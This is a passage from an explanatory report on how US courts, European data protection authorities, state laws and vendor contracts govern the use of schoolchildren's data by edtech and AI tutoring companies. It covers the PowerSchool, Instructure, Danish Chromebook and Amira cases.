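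Q.J. also claimed to be a beneficiary of Chicago's contract with PowerSchool. Alonso allowed this claim because the contract required PowerSchool to serve students directly and protect their data. PowerSchool pointed out that the contract permitted disclosure to subcontractors. Q.J. answered that Heap had collected far more than the contract provided for, and Alonso left the dispute for later. If students can enforce these contracts, a privacy clause could help Owen even if his district never checks whether the vendor follows it.

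The constitutional claims failed. Q.J. argued that PowerSchool had carried out unreasonable searches on the school's behalf, but Alonso held that a contract with a school district doesn't make a company a state actor. He also found no allegation that Chicago had been involved in the improper collection. A vendor that receives records under FERPA because it acts for the school can therefore argue that it is only a private contractor under the Constitution. Courts can accept both positions because the legal tests differ, but the result is hard on families because the company gets a public body's access to records without its constitutional duties.

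### What the Chicago settlement provides

PowerSchool and Chicago's schools agreed in 2026 to pay $17.25 million to settle a student data privacy lawsuit, without admitting wrongdoing. According to The Record's *PowerSchool, Chicago Public Schools to settle student data privacy lawsuit*, more than 10 million people could share the money. If they all filed claims, each would get less than $1.73 before legal fees. Many people never file, so those who do may receive considerably more.

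The settlement's other terms would probably do more for privacy. According to the official website, PowerSchool Naviance Settlement, PowerSchool would tell Heap, Google, Microsoft and another analytics company to delete the students' data. For two years, PowerSchool could use other companies' software in Naviance only if an internal committee found that use lawful, though cloud hosts and similar suppliers would be exempt. Chicago would require vendors that handle student records to state each year, under penalty of perjury, that they reasonably believe they are complying with their contracts and privacy laws.

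That last term addresses a weakness in how districts approve software. Owen's technology director read the vendor's privacy policy once, and nobody had to confirm afterwards that it was still accurate. An executive who might face a perjury charge has a reason to check before signing the vendor's yearly statement, although the statement doesn't prove compliance.

The settlement website describes the deletion of "data and communications" but, unlike the Edmodo order, doesn't mention models. A company that had used the data to develop a product might therefore delete the data but keep what it had learned from it. *$17.25M PowerSchool Settlement Resolves Class Action* reports that the court gave preliminary approval on February 27, 2026, and K-12 Dive reports that the final hearing is set for August 19. Most of the privacy terms take effect only when the court enters final judgment.

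### The contractor defense in California

PowerSchool has also faced a broader lawsuit in San Francisco since May 2024, with Emily Cherkin, a mother, as lead plaintiff. The families allege that PowerSchool collected sensitive data through several products without parents' effective consent, built profiles of children and shared the data with other companies for a fee. PowerSchool denies the allegations and says it is a data processor working solely on behalf of schools.

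PowerSchool argued in its defense that, because federal law lets districts share records with contractors, students could not reasonably expect the data they gave their schools to remain private from the company. Local News Matters reports that Judge James Donato disagreed in March 2025. He reasoned that privacy depends on the circumstances, and that students can reasonably expect schools and their contractors to use the data for "bona fide educational purposes".

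Under the school official exception, Owen's district may lawfully give a vendor his reading scores, but under Donato's reasoning Owen still has a privacy interest in what the vendor does with them. Training a general-purpose model on the scores would be hard to call an educational purpose.

Donato also found that collecting schoolchildren's data for commercial benefit, without telling parents or getting their consent, could be highly offensive to a reasonable person. But the judge had to assume the families' allegations were true, and they went well beyond ordinary product improvement. A vendor that used a few crash reports to fix its software would be in a much stronger position.

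ParentMap's *Seattle Mom Sues PowerSchool Over Student Data Privacy in Schoology, Naviance Platforms* reports that Donato dismissed the families' claims for deceit, unfair competition and statutory larceny, with permission to file them again, but let the privacy and unjust enrichment claims continue. The case was still in progress in June 2026.

### The dismissal of the Instructure case

In August 2025, Judge Stanley Blumenfeld dismissed a similar lawsuit against Instructure, the company behind Canvas, which schools use to post assignments and course materials. Parents from California and Maryland had filed the complaint, *Hernandez-Silva v. Instructure, Inc* (2025), that March. They argued that school consent was not informed because nobody had explained the data practices clearly enough, that it was not voluntary because school is compulsory, and that school staff had no authority to give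 it in place of parents. They also argued that Instructure had offered children nothing in return, because the children were already entitled to an education.

Blumenfeld dismissed the case on the more basic ground that the families had not plausibly alleged specific facts about how Instructure took or used their own data, according to The Recorder's *Kirkland Secures First Dismissal of Children's Privacy Case in EdTech Industry*. He wrote that they couldn't use a lawsuit as "a fishing expedition" to find out whether the company had misused their data. He let them amend most of the claims, but they chose not to, and he entered final judgment on August 14. Instructure said it uses data only to deliver its services.

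The dismissal therefore doesn't endorse school consent, but it shows how hard it can be for parents to get far enough in court to challenge it. Owen's mother can see that the tutor records his voice, but she can't see whether the vendor copied the recording into a training set, and a lawsuit is one of the few ways to make the vendor tell her. Blumenfeld's position is still understandable, because if general suspicion were enough, any family could force any school software company to do an expensive search of its records. A software audit that captured data leaving the child's laptop might satisfy a judge, but it wouldn't reveal what happened to the data after it reached the vendor.

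The families' lawyers planned to appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The judgment permanently ended these families' individual claims but left other families free to bring the class claims. A list from the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah (2026) includes a new case, Hernandez-Silva v. Instructure, among about a dozen suits filed there against the company in May. Since the earlier judgment was final for the original families, the new case presumably raises something different.

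### Pending claims against Google and Microsoft

Parents represented by some of the same lawyers sued Google in April 2025 over its school laptops and Workspace for Education, the successor to the package in the New Mexico case. Poritz reports that the suit, Schwarz v. Google, includes constitutional claims as well as federal and California wiretap claims. The parents say that neither they nor their children agreed to let Google collect thousands of data points about each child's life.

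In July, Google asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that it didn't need parents' consent because it had consent from schools, and that COPPA overrides the state claims (MLex, *Google moves to dismiss edtech privacy suit for collecting K-12 students' data*, 2025). The parents replied that Google was using laws meant to strengthen children's privacy to weaken it (MLex, *Google can't rely on schools to get consent to collect student data*, 2025).

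New Mexico lost on a similar question, but under different laws. Freudenthal decided whether Google had made a reasonable effort to get consent under COPPA. The parents in Schwarz ask whether a school's consent also defeats a wiretap or privacy claim that belongs to the child. Google can argue that it would be strange for a company to face large damages for a practice that federal guidance approves. The parents can answer that the guidance only describes how to comply with COPPA. The motion went to Judge Richard Seeborg, and news outlets don't seem to have reported a ruling on it.

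In August 2026, four students from public schools in Spokane, Washington, brought a proposed class action against Microsoft. They allege that the company's partnerships with schools let it collect and profit from large amounts of student data, in violation of state and federal law, according to Law360's *Microsoft Harvests K-12 Student Data, Class Action Claims*. No court has yet tested these allegations. The December lawsuit over Gemini is also pending.

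### Where the decisions agree and conflict

The decisions that address the school's role all limit it to education. Judge Freudenthal, the most favorable to vendors, still required parents' consent for other commercial uses. The Edmodo order barred the company from using school authorization for advertising, and Judge Donato expected contractors to keep to educational purposes. A vendor also can't expand the school's authority through its terms of service, as Edmodo and IXL tried to do in different ways.

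The decisions conflict over whether schools are the parents' agents. Freudenthal accepted the FTC's description of them as agents, while the Ninth Circuit found that the agency's 1999 statement created no such relationship. The outcomes are compatible because Freudenthal was deciding whether Google had complied with COPPA, and the Ninth Circuit was deciding whether parents had given up their right to go to court. A school's consent might therefore satisfy the FTC without binding the family. This would fit the idea that a district's consent is a public authorization, since a city permit doesn't usually stop a resident from suing over harm caused by the permitted activity.

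The FTC and Freudenthal also disagree about whether vendors may use schools as intermediaries. She allowed Google to rely on schools to collect parents' consent for commercial uses, but the FTC later barred Edmodo from doing so. The Edmodo order binds only Edmodo, so another vendor could still cite her New Mexico decision, though it would be wise to keep proof that parents answered.

Judges also differ on how much compulsory schooling matters. Lin thought it made parents' acceptance of IXL's terms involuntary, and Donato counted it in the families' favor when considering whether PowerSchool's conduct was offensive. The Ninth Circuit wanted evidence that a family could not avoid the particular product. Most families lack such evidence because they have not asked to opt out of a product.

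None of these rulings decides whether a school can authorize AI training. Judges have not had to decide whether using Owen's voice to adjust a tutor's speech recognition is part of the service his district requested, or whether removing his name first would change the answer. They also haven't decided whether a family that wins its case can make a vendor delete a trained model. The Edmodo order shows that the FTC will ask for deletion, but Edmodo agreed to it, so no court ruled on whether it could have been imposed.

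Training a general-purpose model on identifiable data would probably be the easiest use for a family to challenge, because all the decisions on the school's role weigh against it. Proving that the training happened would be harder. Under Blumenfeld's approach, Owen's mother would need specific facts about how her son's data was used before she could demand the vendor's training records. Those facts could come from a contract that required the vendor to disclose any training, or from a model that repeated something only Owen had told it.

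## Rulings by European data protection authorities

Denmark's data protection authority ruled in January 2024 on whether a school can let a vendor use children's data to improve its products, a question American judges have not decided. The law it applied usually doesn't require anyone to consent for the child.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies in the European Union and in Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. It requires an organization to have a legal basis for each purpose for which it uses personal data, and consent is only one of the six possible bases. Independent national authorities investigate complaints and can order an organization to change its practices. Most can also impose fines.

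### Why European schools seldom rely on consent

Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, so a person must be able to refuse or withdraw it without negative consequences. According to the regulation's preamble, this is unlikely when there is a clear imbalance between the two sides, particularly when one is a public authority. In 2019, Sweden's data protection authority applied this principle to a school in Skellefteå that had tested facial recognition for taking attendance. The families of the 22 students had agreed to the test, but the authority found their consent invalid because the students depended on the school. It fined the local school board 200,000 kronor.

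Owen's mother would have the same difficulty. The form would come from the school that grades her son, and if she refused, he might spend the lesson on a worksheet. Her signature could mean that she liked the tutor or only that she didn't want to make trouble. A school can still ask for consent to things a family can easily do without, such as a photograph on its website.

For teaching, schools normally rely on the public task as their legal basis rather than consent. A public body may use personal data when this is necessary for a task in the public interest that European or national law gives it. According to Datatilsynet's *Brug af Google Chromebooks og Workspace for Education* (2024), the Danish authority's main decision on school laptops, the law doesn't have to mention the particular software or data, but it must be clearer the more a use intrudes on people.

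Danish public bodies have wide discretion to judge what is "necessary" for their work, and they don't have to choose the method that uses the least data if it would keep them from doing the job as the legislature intended. The necessity test therefore does little to make a school choose a product that uses less data, but it does more to limit what the supplier may do with the data afterwards.

### Controllers and processors

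The controller is the organization that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. In Denmark, the municipality runs the local schools and is normally the controller. A vendor that only operates a reading tutor for the municipality is a processor, and the vendor's suppliers, such as the developer of the language model, are sub-processors.

A processor resembles a company that qualifies as a school official under FERPA, but the European roles depend more explicitly on why the data is used. If Owen's vendor kept his recordings for its own project, it would become a controller for that project, and the municipality would need a legal basis for giving it the recordings. The same company can therefore be a processor for a child's essays and a controller for the record of which buttons the child pressed.

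School photographers are a simpler example of a company acting for itself. *Nyt om persondataret i Danmark* (Goldschmieding, 2026) reports that the Danish authority considers the photographer and the school separate controllers when the photographer takes class pictures and portraits. Four of the five companies the authority inspected kept photographs for one to three years so that families could reorder them, and the fifth kept them for ten. The authority saw no real business need to keep them beyond two or three years and asked one company to adjust its policy. A vendor that keeps recordings in case they become useful would have more difficulty justifying it, since it has no reorders to fill.

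### The Danish Chromebook case

The case began in 2019, when a father in Helsingør, Denmark, found his eight-year-old son's name and school on YouTube. A friend had borrowed the boy's school computer and posted a message, according to The Local's *Danish municipalities failed to protect kids data on school laptops* (2024). The father complained, and the data protection authority began to examine what else the laptops sent to Google.

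The Danish data protection authority criticized Helsingør in 2021 and ordered it to assess the risks. In July 2022, the authority banned the municipality from processing personal data with Google Workspace until Helsingør had done the required assessments and brought its practices into line with the law. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, describes the ban in *The Danish DPA imposes a ban on the use of Google Workspace*. The Danish authority suspended the ban in September. By late October, it had ordered Helsingør and 52 other municipalities to map what data went to Google, for what purposes, and in which role Google received it.

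KL, the association of Danish municipalities, responded on behalf of all of them in June 2023. Google was a processor for the documents children wrote in Workspace. It was a controller for "service data", mostly diagnostic information about how they used the product, and for all personal data in the laptops' operating system and the Chrome browser. No agreement between the municipalities and Google covered the operating system or the browser. Google's general terms applied instead, and those were between Google and the user, meaning the pupils and their parents.

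Google divided its own purposes for using pupils' data into "original" and "derived" ones. The original purposes included delivering the services, making them more secure and reliable, and communicating with the municipalities. The derived purposes were maintaining and improving the products, measuring their performance and developing new features. In January 2024, the authority decided that municipalities could pass pupils' data to Google for the original purposes but not for the derived ones.

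KL argued that the municipalities only needed a legal basis for delivering the service, and that Google's later uses were a separate question. The authority rejected this because the municipalities knew about those uses when they handed over the data. A public body has to justify every purpose it knows of when it hands over data. Under this rule, an American district that accepts terms allowing "product improvement" would have to justify that use too, even if it only wanted a word processor.

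KL's practical argument was better. Software goes out of date unless its makers learn how people use it, and Danish law expects computing to be part of every school subject. Google added that its engineers had no interest in individual children and looked at large sets of figures, such as failure rates, linked to a pseudonymous ID instead of a device's serial number.

The authority agreed that teaching tools have to develop and that this use of data was less intrusive than many. But the improvements also benefited an operating system and a browser that Google offers to everyone, and the data came from children who had to use those products. Nothing in the relevant 1993 provisions of the schools act or their drafting history suggested that parliament had meant municipalities to supply pupils' data for a company's general product development. A government digital strategy that KL cited couldn't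 provide the missing legal basis, because it wasn't legislation.

This reasoning leaves some room for a vendor that sells only to schools to argue that its improvements go back into classrooms and not into a browser for the general public. However, the authority's order also covered improvements to Workspace for Education itself, so a Danish municipality would be unwise to rely on that argument without a clearer law.

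### How the Danish case ended

The authority gave the municipalities until August 1, 2024 to comply and suggested three ways to do so. The municipalities could stop the data flows, Google could give up the disputed uses, or parliament could pass a law permitting those uses. KL asked the government for a legal basis in February. Before the government provided one, Google agreed to stop using the data for the disputed purposes, as DK Nyt's *KL* reported in June. The authority accepted this solution in July, according to DK Nyt's *Datatilsynet godkender Chromebook-løsning* (2024).

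Google's decision weakens the claim that a company can't provide a service without using the data to improve its product. Schools kept their laptops, and Google could still learn from its many other users. A small company with only school customers might find it harder to give up the same data.

Allan Frank, a lawyer and security specialist at the authority, said that municipalities also needed reasonable ways to check that Google kept to the contract. They can check their own settings but can't easily look inside Google's systems. Goldschmieding reports that the authority later warned municipalities that they would probably be breaking the law if they had not configured the software as KL specified. KL's settings were meant to block uses without a legal basis.

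The final ruling, on January 29, 2026, included that warning but dealt mainly with Google's sub-processors. Jarbekk and Axelsson explain in *Privacy Corner* that data could pass from Google's Irish company to the United States and on to suppliers in countries including India, Mexico and Taiwan. The municipalities had not checked whether authorities in those countries could demand access to the data, and a contract between two companies can't prevent a government from doing so. All 51 municipalities received "serious criticism", a formal reprimand, but apparently no fine.

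The authority remarked that the municipalities could have avoided the case by doing the assessments before they bought the product. It also required controllers using software that changes often to be able to show that their use of data is still lawful after each change, or else stop using the product or find another supplier. If an update added a chat assistant to a word processor, for example, the municipality would have to assess the assistant too.

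Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, inspected 50 municipalities in 2025 and called its findings alarming because schools were using hundreds of digital tools that nobody had assessed well enough. Several municipalities wanted more coordination, without which each would have to investigate the same products alone.

Iceland's authority investigated the use of Google Workspace in the country's five largest municipalities and fined all five. It found that Google processed pupils' data for its own purposes as well as on the municipalities' instructions. The fines included €16,590 for Reykjanesbær, according to EDPB's *Icelandic SA*, and €19,907 for Kópavogur. These sums are small, but they fell on the public bodies rather than the company whose purposes were in dispute, a weakness FERPA shares.

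### The Austrian decisions on Microsoft

Austria's authority directed its orders more at the vendor. In June 2024, the privacy campaign group noyb filed two complaints about Microsoft 365 Education, Microsoft's office software for schools. A pupil's father had asked what data the product collected about his child. CyberInsider's *Austrian DPA finds Microsoft 365 illegally tracked students* reports that the school, the education ministry and Microsoft referred him to one another, and none could tell him. It also reports that the authority held all three jointly responsible.

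In its first decision, in October 2025, the authority found that Microsoft had violated the right of access, which entitles people to see the data an organization holds about them. It ordered the company to grant that access. noyb's open questions included whether Microsoft had sent personal data to LinkedIn, OpenAI or the advertising company Xandr. The authority also required the school and the ministry to provide more information, but acknowledged that Microsoft had not fully informed the ministry, which left local schools practically unable to meet their own duties. Techzine's *Microsoft 365 Education violates GDPR* adds that the authority ordered the deletion of data connected with tracking cookies.

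The second decision, dated January 21, 2026, dealt with cookies, small files that Microsoft had placed on a pupil's device without consent. According to noyb (2026), Microsoft's own documentation lists their purposes as analyzing behavior, collecting browser data and advertising. This doesn't prove that the pupil saw an advertisement. The authority gave Microsoft four weeks to stop using cookies that were "not technically necessary" (order quoted by AFP). Microsoft said it was reviewing the decision and that its product met data protection requirements.

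Microsoft had also argued that its Irish subsidiary was in charge of the product in Europe, which could have moved the case to Ireland's regulator, but the authority found that the American parent company made the relevant decisions. The school and the ministry both said they had not known about the cookies before noyb complained. Much of the public account comes from noyb, a party to these cases, but its description of the school's ignorance fits the rest of the evidence. If the school did not know about the cookies, it had not decided that its teaching required them.

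### Owen's tutor under European law

The Danish and Austrian cases concerned laptops and office software, but their reasoning also applies to an AI tutor. If Owen went to school in Denmark, his municipality could probably use its teaching task to justify sending his voice to the vendor. It would first have to find out who supplied the language model and where that company kept the data. Using his data to repair a crash would also be easy to defend, since the Danish authority accepted the use of data for security and reliability.

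Using a pupil's recordings to adjust an AI tutor's speech recognition would be legally doubtful without a clearer law. This position is stricter than the FTC's 2024 proposal, which would have let a vendor use identifiable data to improve the service the school had authorized. Using the recordings to train a general-purpose model for law firms would almost certainly fall outside the municipality's task, because the Danish authority had already objected to the use of pupils' data to improve a browser for the general public.

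Removing Owen's name would help the vendor less under the GDPR than under FERPA. The regulation doesn't cover truly anonymous data, but data with a code in place of his name is still personal if someone can link it to him. The Danish authority rejected the derived purposes even though Google worked with pseudonymous and aggregated data.

### Whether parents have less say

A school that relies on the public task basis doesn't have to pretend that Owen's mother agreed, but she also loses the chance to refuse. A parent who dislikes the tutor may find this worse than an American permission form. When Frank announced the 2024 decision, he said that citizens can't opt out when public bodies use their data, so the authority particularly expects those bodies to do the required analyses and document them (Datatilsynet, 2024).

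Under the GDPR, parents can still ask to see their child's data and object to a particular use on grounds relating to their child's situation. The public body must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. If Owen's family were hiding from a violent parent, his mother would have a strong case. She could also complain to the data protection authority or go to court, whereas an American parent can't sue under FERPA or COPPA.

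A complaint can achieve more than a refusal. If the father in Helsingør had declined to sign a form, he might have protected his son. His complaint eventually stopped Google from using data for the disputed purposes in about fifty municipalities. But his son was eight when the case began and would have been about thirteen when Google stopped, so the remedy came too late for much of his schooling.

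The Danish authority invited lawmakers to decide how far citizens' data should go to private companies "as part of the social contract". Parliament could also have passed a law letting schools carry on, as KL wanted. The GDPR requires such a law to serve the public interest and be proportionate, which would make general-purpose training hard to justify but might allow some product improvement. Owen's mother could still be outvoted, but lawmakers would have to state the purpose publicly, which his district did not do when it accepted the vendor's terms.

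A municipality that relied on its public task as the legal basis for using the tutor could still let the vendor ask families separately for consent to training. That consent would be more credible if the tutor worked equally well for children whose parents refused and the teacher never learned which families had refused.

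## What school contracts allow vendors to do with data

No American regulator has ruled, as the Danish authority did, on using student data to improve products, so what a vendor may do with Owen's data depends largely on the terms his district accepted. FERPA limits the vendor to the purposes for which the school disclosed the records, and the FTC's guidance limits it to the service the school requested. The district describes both in the contract.

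### Early cloud contracts

For *Privacy and Cloud Computing in Public Schools* (2013), Joel Reidenberg and colleagues at Fordham Law School used open-records laws to request agreements, policies and parental notices from a national sample of districts. They found that 95% of districts relied on cloud services but only a quarter told parents about them. Fewer than 25% of the agreements stated why the district was disclosing student information, and fewer than 7% restricted vendors from selling it or using it for marketing. Many agreements let the vendor change the terms without notice.

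The study showed what vendors were free to do with data, but a company might never sell data that its contract lets it sell. Still, FERPA requires the district to directly control how the vendor uses the records, and it can hardly control uses that the contract doesn't mention. The figures also date from before most states had laws on the subject.

### State laws

California passed the Student Online Personal Information Protection Act (SOPIPA) in 2014. It binds vendors that design and market online services for schools, whatever their contracts allow. They may not sell students' information, use it for targeted advertising, or build profiles of students except for school purposes. But the law expressly lets a vendor use information to maintain, develop, support, improve or diagnose its own service. If Owen lived in California, the vendor could probably use his recordings, with his name still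 attached, to adjust the tutor's speech recognition.

The vendor may also use de-identified data to improve its other educational products. The 2014 text doesn't mention AI training. The uses it lists are mostly educational, so no clause permits training a general-purpose model on de-identified sentences, but none plainly forbids it.

New York's Education Law 2-d, also from 2014, is stricter. It bars vendors from using students' personal information for commercial purposes, which the state's regulations define to include using student data to develop, improve or market products or services to students. Read literally, this could stop the vendor from using Owen's voice to improve the tutor. The vendor would answer that accurate speech recognition is part of what the district bought. New York districts must also publish the purposes for which each vendor may use the data, so Owen's mother would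 learn more than she did from the phrase "adaptive literacy support".

Illinois's Student Online Personal Protection Act (SOPPA) has a product improvement clause like California's but regulates the contract more closely. Since July 2021, a district has needed a written agreement that names the product and the categories of data, and it must post information about its vendors online. Owen's technology director could have relied on the vendor's ordinary terms only if they contained the required clauses. State officials do most of the enforcement under all three laws.

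### The National Data Privacy Agreement

Few districts have the staff to negotiate hundreds of contracts, so many use a template. One is the National Data Privacy Agreement, first published in 2020 by the Student Data Privacy Consortium, whose members include districts, state agencies and vendors. A vendor that signs it with one district can offer the same terms to others in the state, so small districts can avoid negotiations they would probably lose.

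The 2020 version lets the vendor use identifiable student data only for the services listed in the agreement or for purposes the law authorizes. The vendor may also use de-identified data for research and development on its educational products, and may continue after the contract ends, even if the district has asked for the student data back. A vendor could de-identify Owen's transcripts in May, lose the district's contract in June, and still be using the transcripts to train its next reading tutor a year later.

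The limit to educational products ought to rule out training a model for law firms. But the same clause permits any use of de-identified data that FERPA allows, and FERPA doesn't restrict such data. A vendor could argue that this broader permission makes the limit irrelevant. A district can add a ban on AI training in an exhibit for additional terms, if the vendor will sign it.

### The standard signed by Microsoft and the teachers' union

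The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) persuaded Microsoft to accept such a ban in September 2026. The National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) is a 31-page memorandum signed on September 7 by Randi Weingarten, the union's president, and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. The academy came out of a five-year, $23 million partnership between the union and Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Sparks. The academy would therefore be enforcing the standard against its own partners.

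The memorandum defines training as any use of data to alter an AI model's weights, parameters or behaviors. A company that signs may not use student or staff data to train or even benchmark a model. The ban covers data collected before the company signed, de-identified data, and artificial data generated from real data, and it continues after the agreement ends. Apart from a narrow exception for safety, no company bound by these terms could train a model on Owen's sentence about the dog, with or without his name. This rule is much firmer than those in FERPA or the 2020 template.

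The memorandum has separate rules for telemetry, which it limits to de-identified technical and operational data. The company may use telemetry to improve its products. Owen's clicks and pauses would start as student data, which the memorandum defines to include metadata and behavioral patterns, and would become telemetry once the company removed the link to him. His sentences should stay protected, because what a child writes about his father is unlikely to count as technical data.

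Companies may not use student data to train any AI model, but the ban on using telemetry covers only "generative-model training". This seems to leave them free to train other kinds of models on telemetry, such as one that predicts which exercises children abandon. The harm may be small, because the memorandum separately forbids using telemetry to profile students or personalize the AI's output for individual students. Still, a parent who hears that a company won't train AI on student data would probably not expect this kind of training. The arrangement also assumes that de-identified clicks can't be traced to a child.

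The safety exception lets a company process student data to detect or prevent harm, including self-harm, grooming, bullying and security attacks. The company may also use the data to improve a particular safety classifier, a model that separates dangerous messages from harmless ones. A child's message about suicide could therefore help train a classifier. This use is easy to defend, because a classifier developed without examples of how ten-year-olds write about suicide would probably miss some of their messages.

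The memorandum allows the safety function to be part of a broader model, so an adjustment made for safety may also change how that model does everything else. The company must prove that it stayed within the exception. If the academy asks, a senior officer must confirm in writing each year that no improvements derived from student data passed from safety systems into other models. That confirmation is reliable only if the company can trace such improvements.

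### Products and suppliers outside the standard

The standard applies to generative AI products designed and marketed primarily for education and used through accounts under an agreement with the school. It excludes general-purpose software for productivity, communication, search and workplace assistance, even when schools license it. This is a large exclusion, since much of the AI in schools arrives inside office software and search engines. A chat assistant in a word processor could arguably fall on either side. A district's ordinary contract still governs the excluded products. Microsoft's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, a two-page summary for schools and families, doesn't mention the exclusion.

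The standard would have little effect on Owen's tutor even if the developer of its language model signed. It covers products that a company provides under its own agreement with a school, and Owen's district has no agreement with the developer. The tutor's vendor would have to sign too. The vendor would then be responsible for its suppliers, because the training ban extends to the subcontractors that process data for it.

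### Consent for children under 13

The standard divides responsibility for parental consent using the European terms controller and processor. Where the law requires verifiable parental consent, a company acting as a controller may not collect data from children under 13 without it. If the company is a processor, the district must get that consent or choose which products to turn off, and the company must give the district a way to record which children have consent. Microsoft states in an addendum that it acts as a processor, so in practice responsibility for consent falls to the district.

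This clause resembles the Edmodo terms that the FTC called unfair. Microsoft has a reasonable answer, because the clause applies only where the law requires a parent's consent, and a school can often authorize educational uses itself. But the addendum also makes the school responsible for "any required notice", which is the vendor's job under COPPA. The memorandum is also inconsistent on this point, since it provides elsewhere that nothing in the standard imposes an obligation on a district.

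One of its ten principles is titled "Meaningful Consent and Transparency for Families". It requires plain-language guides, a list of common questions and a process for inquiries, but includes no decision for parents to make.

### Who can enforce the standard

A district gets these protections only if it asks for them. Since November 1, any American district has been able to add them to a new or existing Microsoft agreement without renegotiating it. The district can then enforce them like the rest of its contract, by seeking damages or by ending the agreement if Microsoft doesn't fix a serious breach.

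The academy can also enforce the standard, but for most breaches the process is slow. It must discuss the problem with the company and allow a reasonable time to fix it, for which the memorandum sets no deadline. If they still disagree, senior representatives must meet before the academy can revoke the company's participation and publicly announce it. In urgent cases, including prohibited training, the academy or a district can ask a court for an immediate order.

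Families have no express right to enforce the contract's terms, and the section on family guides rules this out. A student could try arguing, as in the Chicago case, that the district's contract was meant to benefit students, but a court might not read a software license the same way.

The memorandum runs for two years, and a company can withdraw on 60 days' notice. A district is safer if it puts the protections in its own contract, because the company must still honor that contract even if the academy revokes its participation.

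### Training terms at the large AI companies

*Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (Modan, 2026) reports that on November 10 Anthropic signed an agreement aligned with the standard. Its terms apply to the company's existing agreements with school districts. In September the union was still negotiating with OpenAI. OpenAI and Google limit training in their own terms for business and school customers, but both allow it if the customer agrees.

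| Company and terms | Training on data from school accounts | Main exception or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, for districts that adopt the September 2026 standard | Banned for student and staff data, including de-identified data | Safety classifiers; de-identified telemetry may improve products but not train generative models |
| Anthropic, November 2026 agreement | Student and educator information only for authorized educational purposes; Anthropic had already promised not to train on what teachers type into Claude for Teachers | Teachers may still need district approval to upload student work |
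| Google Workspace, 2025 terms | No training on customer data by default | The customer can give permission |
| OpenAI business and education services, 2025 terms | No training on customer content by default | The customer can agree to it |

Terms that let the customer permit training make sense for a law firm buying an AI service, because the firm is deciding about its own documents. When the customer is a school district, most of the documents are children's. The district could agree to training under these terms even though neither FERPA nor COPPA would let it authorize training a general-purpose model on identifiable data.

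These promises apply to school accounts. A teenager who does homework on a personal account is covered by the company's consumer terms, which may allow training on their data unless they turn it off.

### The Amira dispute in New Mexico

A dispute in New Mexico concerns a product much like Owen's tutor. Amira Learning's software listens to young children read aloud, scores their reading and gives them practice. The state's Public Education Department pays for it and requires it for reading assessment from kindergarten to second grade, unless a district opts out and uses another test. According to the reporter Jesse Jones, Albuquerque also used it to record third graders and four-year-olds in pre-kindergarten every week.

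In late July, Santa Fe's superintendent paused the program until the department gave directions on student privacy. Los Alamos also declined to use it, according to Robbins (2026) in *School Districts Push Back Against State-Required AI Reading Assessments*. In August, parents and other advocates in Albuquerque presented nearly 800 signatures calling for an immediate halt. One of their objections was that the district's opt-out form didn't mention AI. The district kept the software but said it would record less and delete more, according to KUNM's *THURS* (2026). *Amira pushes back on New Mexico lawmakers* (Willis, 2026) reports that the Las Cruces district also deleted recordings.

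A bipartisan group of 35 state legislators then asked the department to require parental consent before anyone collects data from children, except in extenuating circumstances. They also worried about "model drift", the possibility that the software's performance could change as the company trained it on children's voices. Amira disputed their concerns. Romero (2026), in *Lawmakers voice concerns over use of Amira AI in public schools*, counted 18 opt-outs by September 1 among the state's 89 districts and 100 charter schools.

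The department's spokesperson replied that Amira is not generative AI, a chatbot or a large language model. This doesn't answer the question about training, because speech recognition systems are also trained on recordings. It also means the Microsoft standard, which covers only generative AI, would not apply to Amira's reading assessment even if the company signed it.

### What Amira tells schools about training

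Amira Learning's undated statement *Security of Student Data* describes how the company trained its models to detect reading errors. The company selected a sample of student recordings that represented different accents, ages and reading levels, and anonymized them. People then marked whether the child had read each word correctly, and the company trained the models on the marked recordings.

Amira Learning's other documents are harder to reconcile with this and with each other. Its *Privacy Policy* (2026), last updated on July 20, states that the company uses recordings of students' voices to improve the AI models behind its services. Its *Trust Center* limits this use to "anonymized data-derived features, not recordings or identities". Its *Privacy & Security* denies that the company uses recordings "directly" to train models and states that it trains only on de-identified data. Its *Amira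 Data Privacy*, a sheet available to parents on the Idaho education department's website, states that voice data is "used only to support instruction".

The company may have changed its practice over time. It may also distinguish a recording from measurements taken from it, such as how long a child held a vowel. The difference matters for privacy if the measurements can't identify anyone. But a parent who doesn't want a company to learn from her child's voice would object to the use of either.

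Amira Learning's promise about outside companies is clearer. *Amira's Privacy Commitement* pledges that student data never trains "public" AI models or enters platforms such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. If this is accurate, the dispute is about using student data to improve Amira's product, not to train general-purpose models.

There is a good case for training Amira on children's recordings. The Albuquerque advocates also feared that it was biased against children who aren't native English speakers. A model trained on few such children will probably mark more of their correct words as errors, and the obvious remedy is to train it on more recordings of them. That justifies collecting some children's recordings, but not collecting them from every classroom where the state requires the software. Amira could recruit families who agree, though this would cost more and take longer.

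### Deletion settings and the proposed rule

Many of the concessions in New Mexico concerned deletion. The department gave districts more options, including daily deletion and not saving recordings at all. But Amira has separate settings for audio retention and "model improvement," so turning off the first doesn't turn off the second. A district that stopped saving recordings could wrongly believe it had also ended training.

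The documents also differ on retention. According to the privacy and security page, Amira by default never saves practice audio and deletes assessment audio within 48 hours of scoring. Under the July policy, recordings remain available while the student is actively using Amira under the school's license. An official who had read only one of these documents could give parents the wrong answer, and the district's own agreement might contain a third retention rule.

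On the same page, Amira explains that parents "consent through their educational agencies", meaning the state department and the district. It cites FERPA's school official exception, the one route that involves no consent from anyone. Families were also further from the decision than in Owen's case, because a state department chose the product and districts then had to opt out if they didn't want it.

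In early November, New Mexico's education department was considering a student data privacy rule. The proposal would allow some AI training and would not apply to existing vendor contracts, according to Willis (2026), in *New Mexico student privacy proposal would allow some AI training*. It would also let contracts determine some uses of the data. The department says Amira's recordings are not biometric voiceprints, which are measurements of a voice used to recognize the speaker. Amira denies making any voiceprints.

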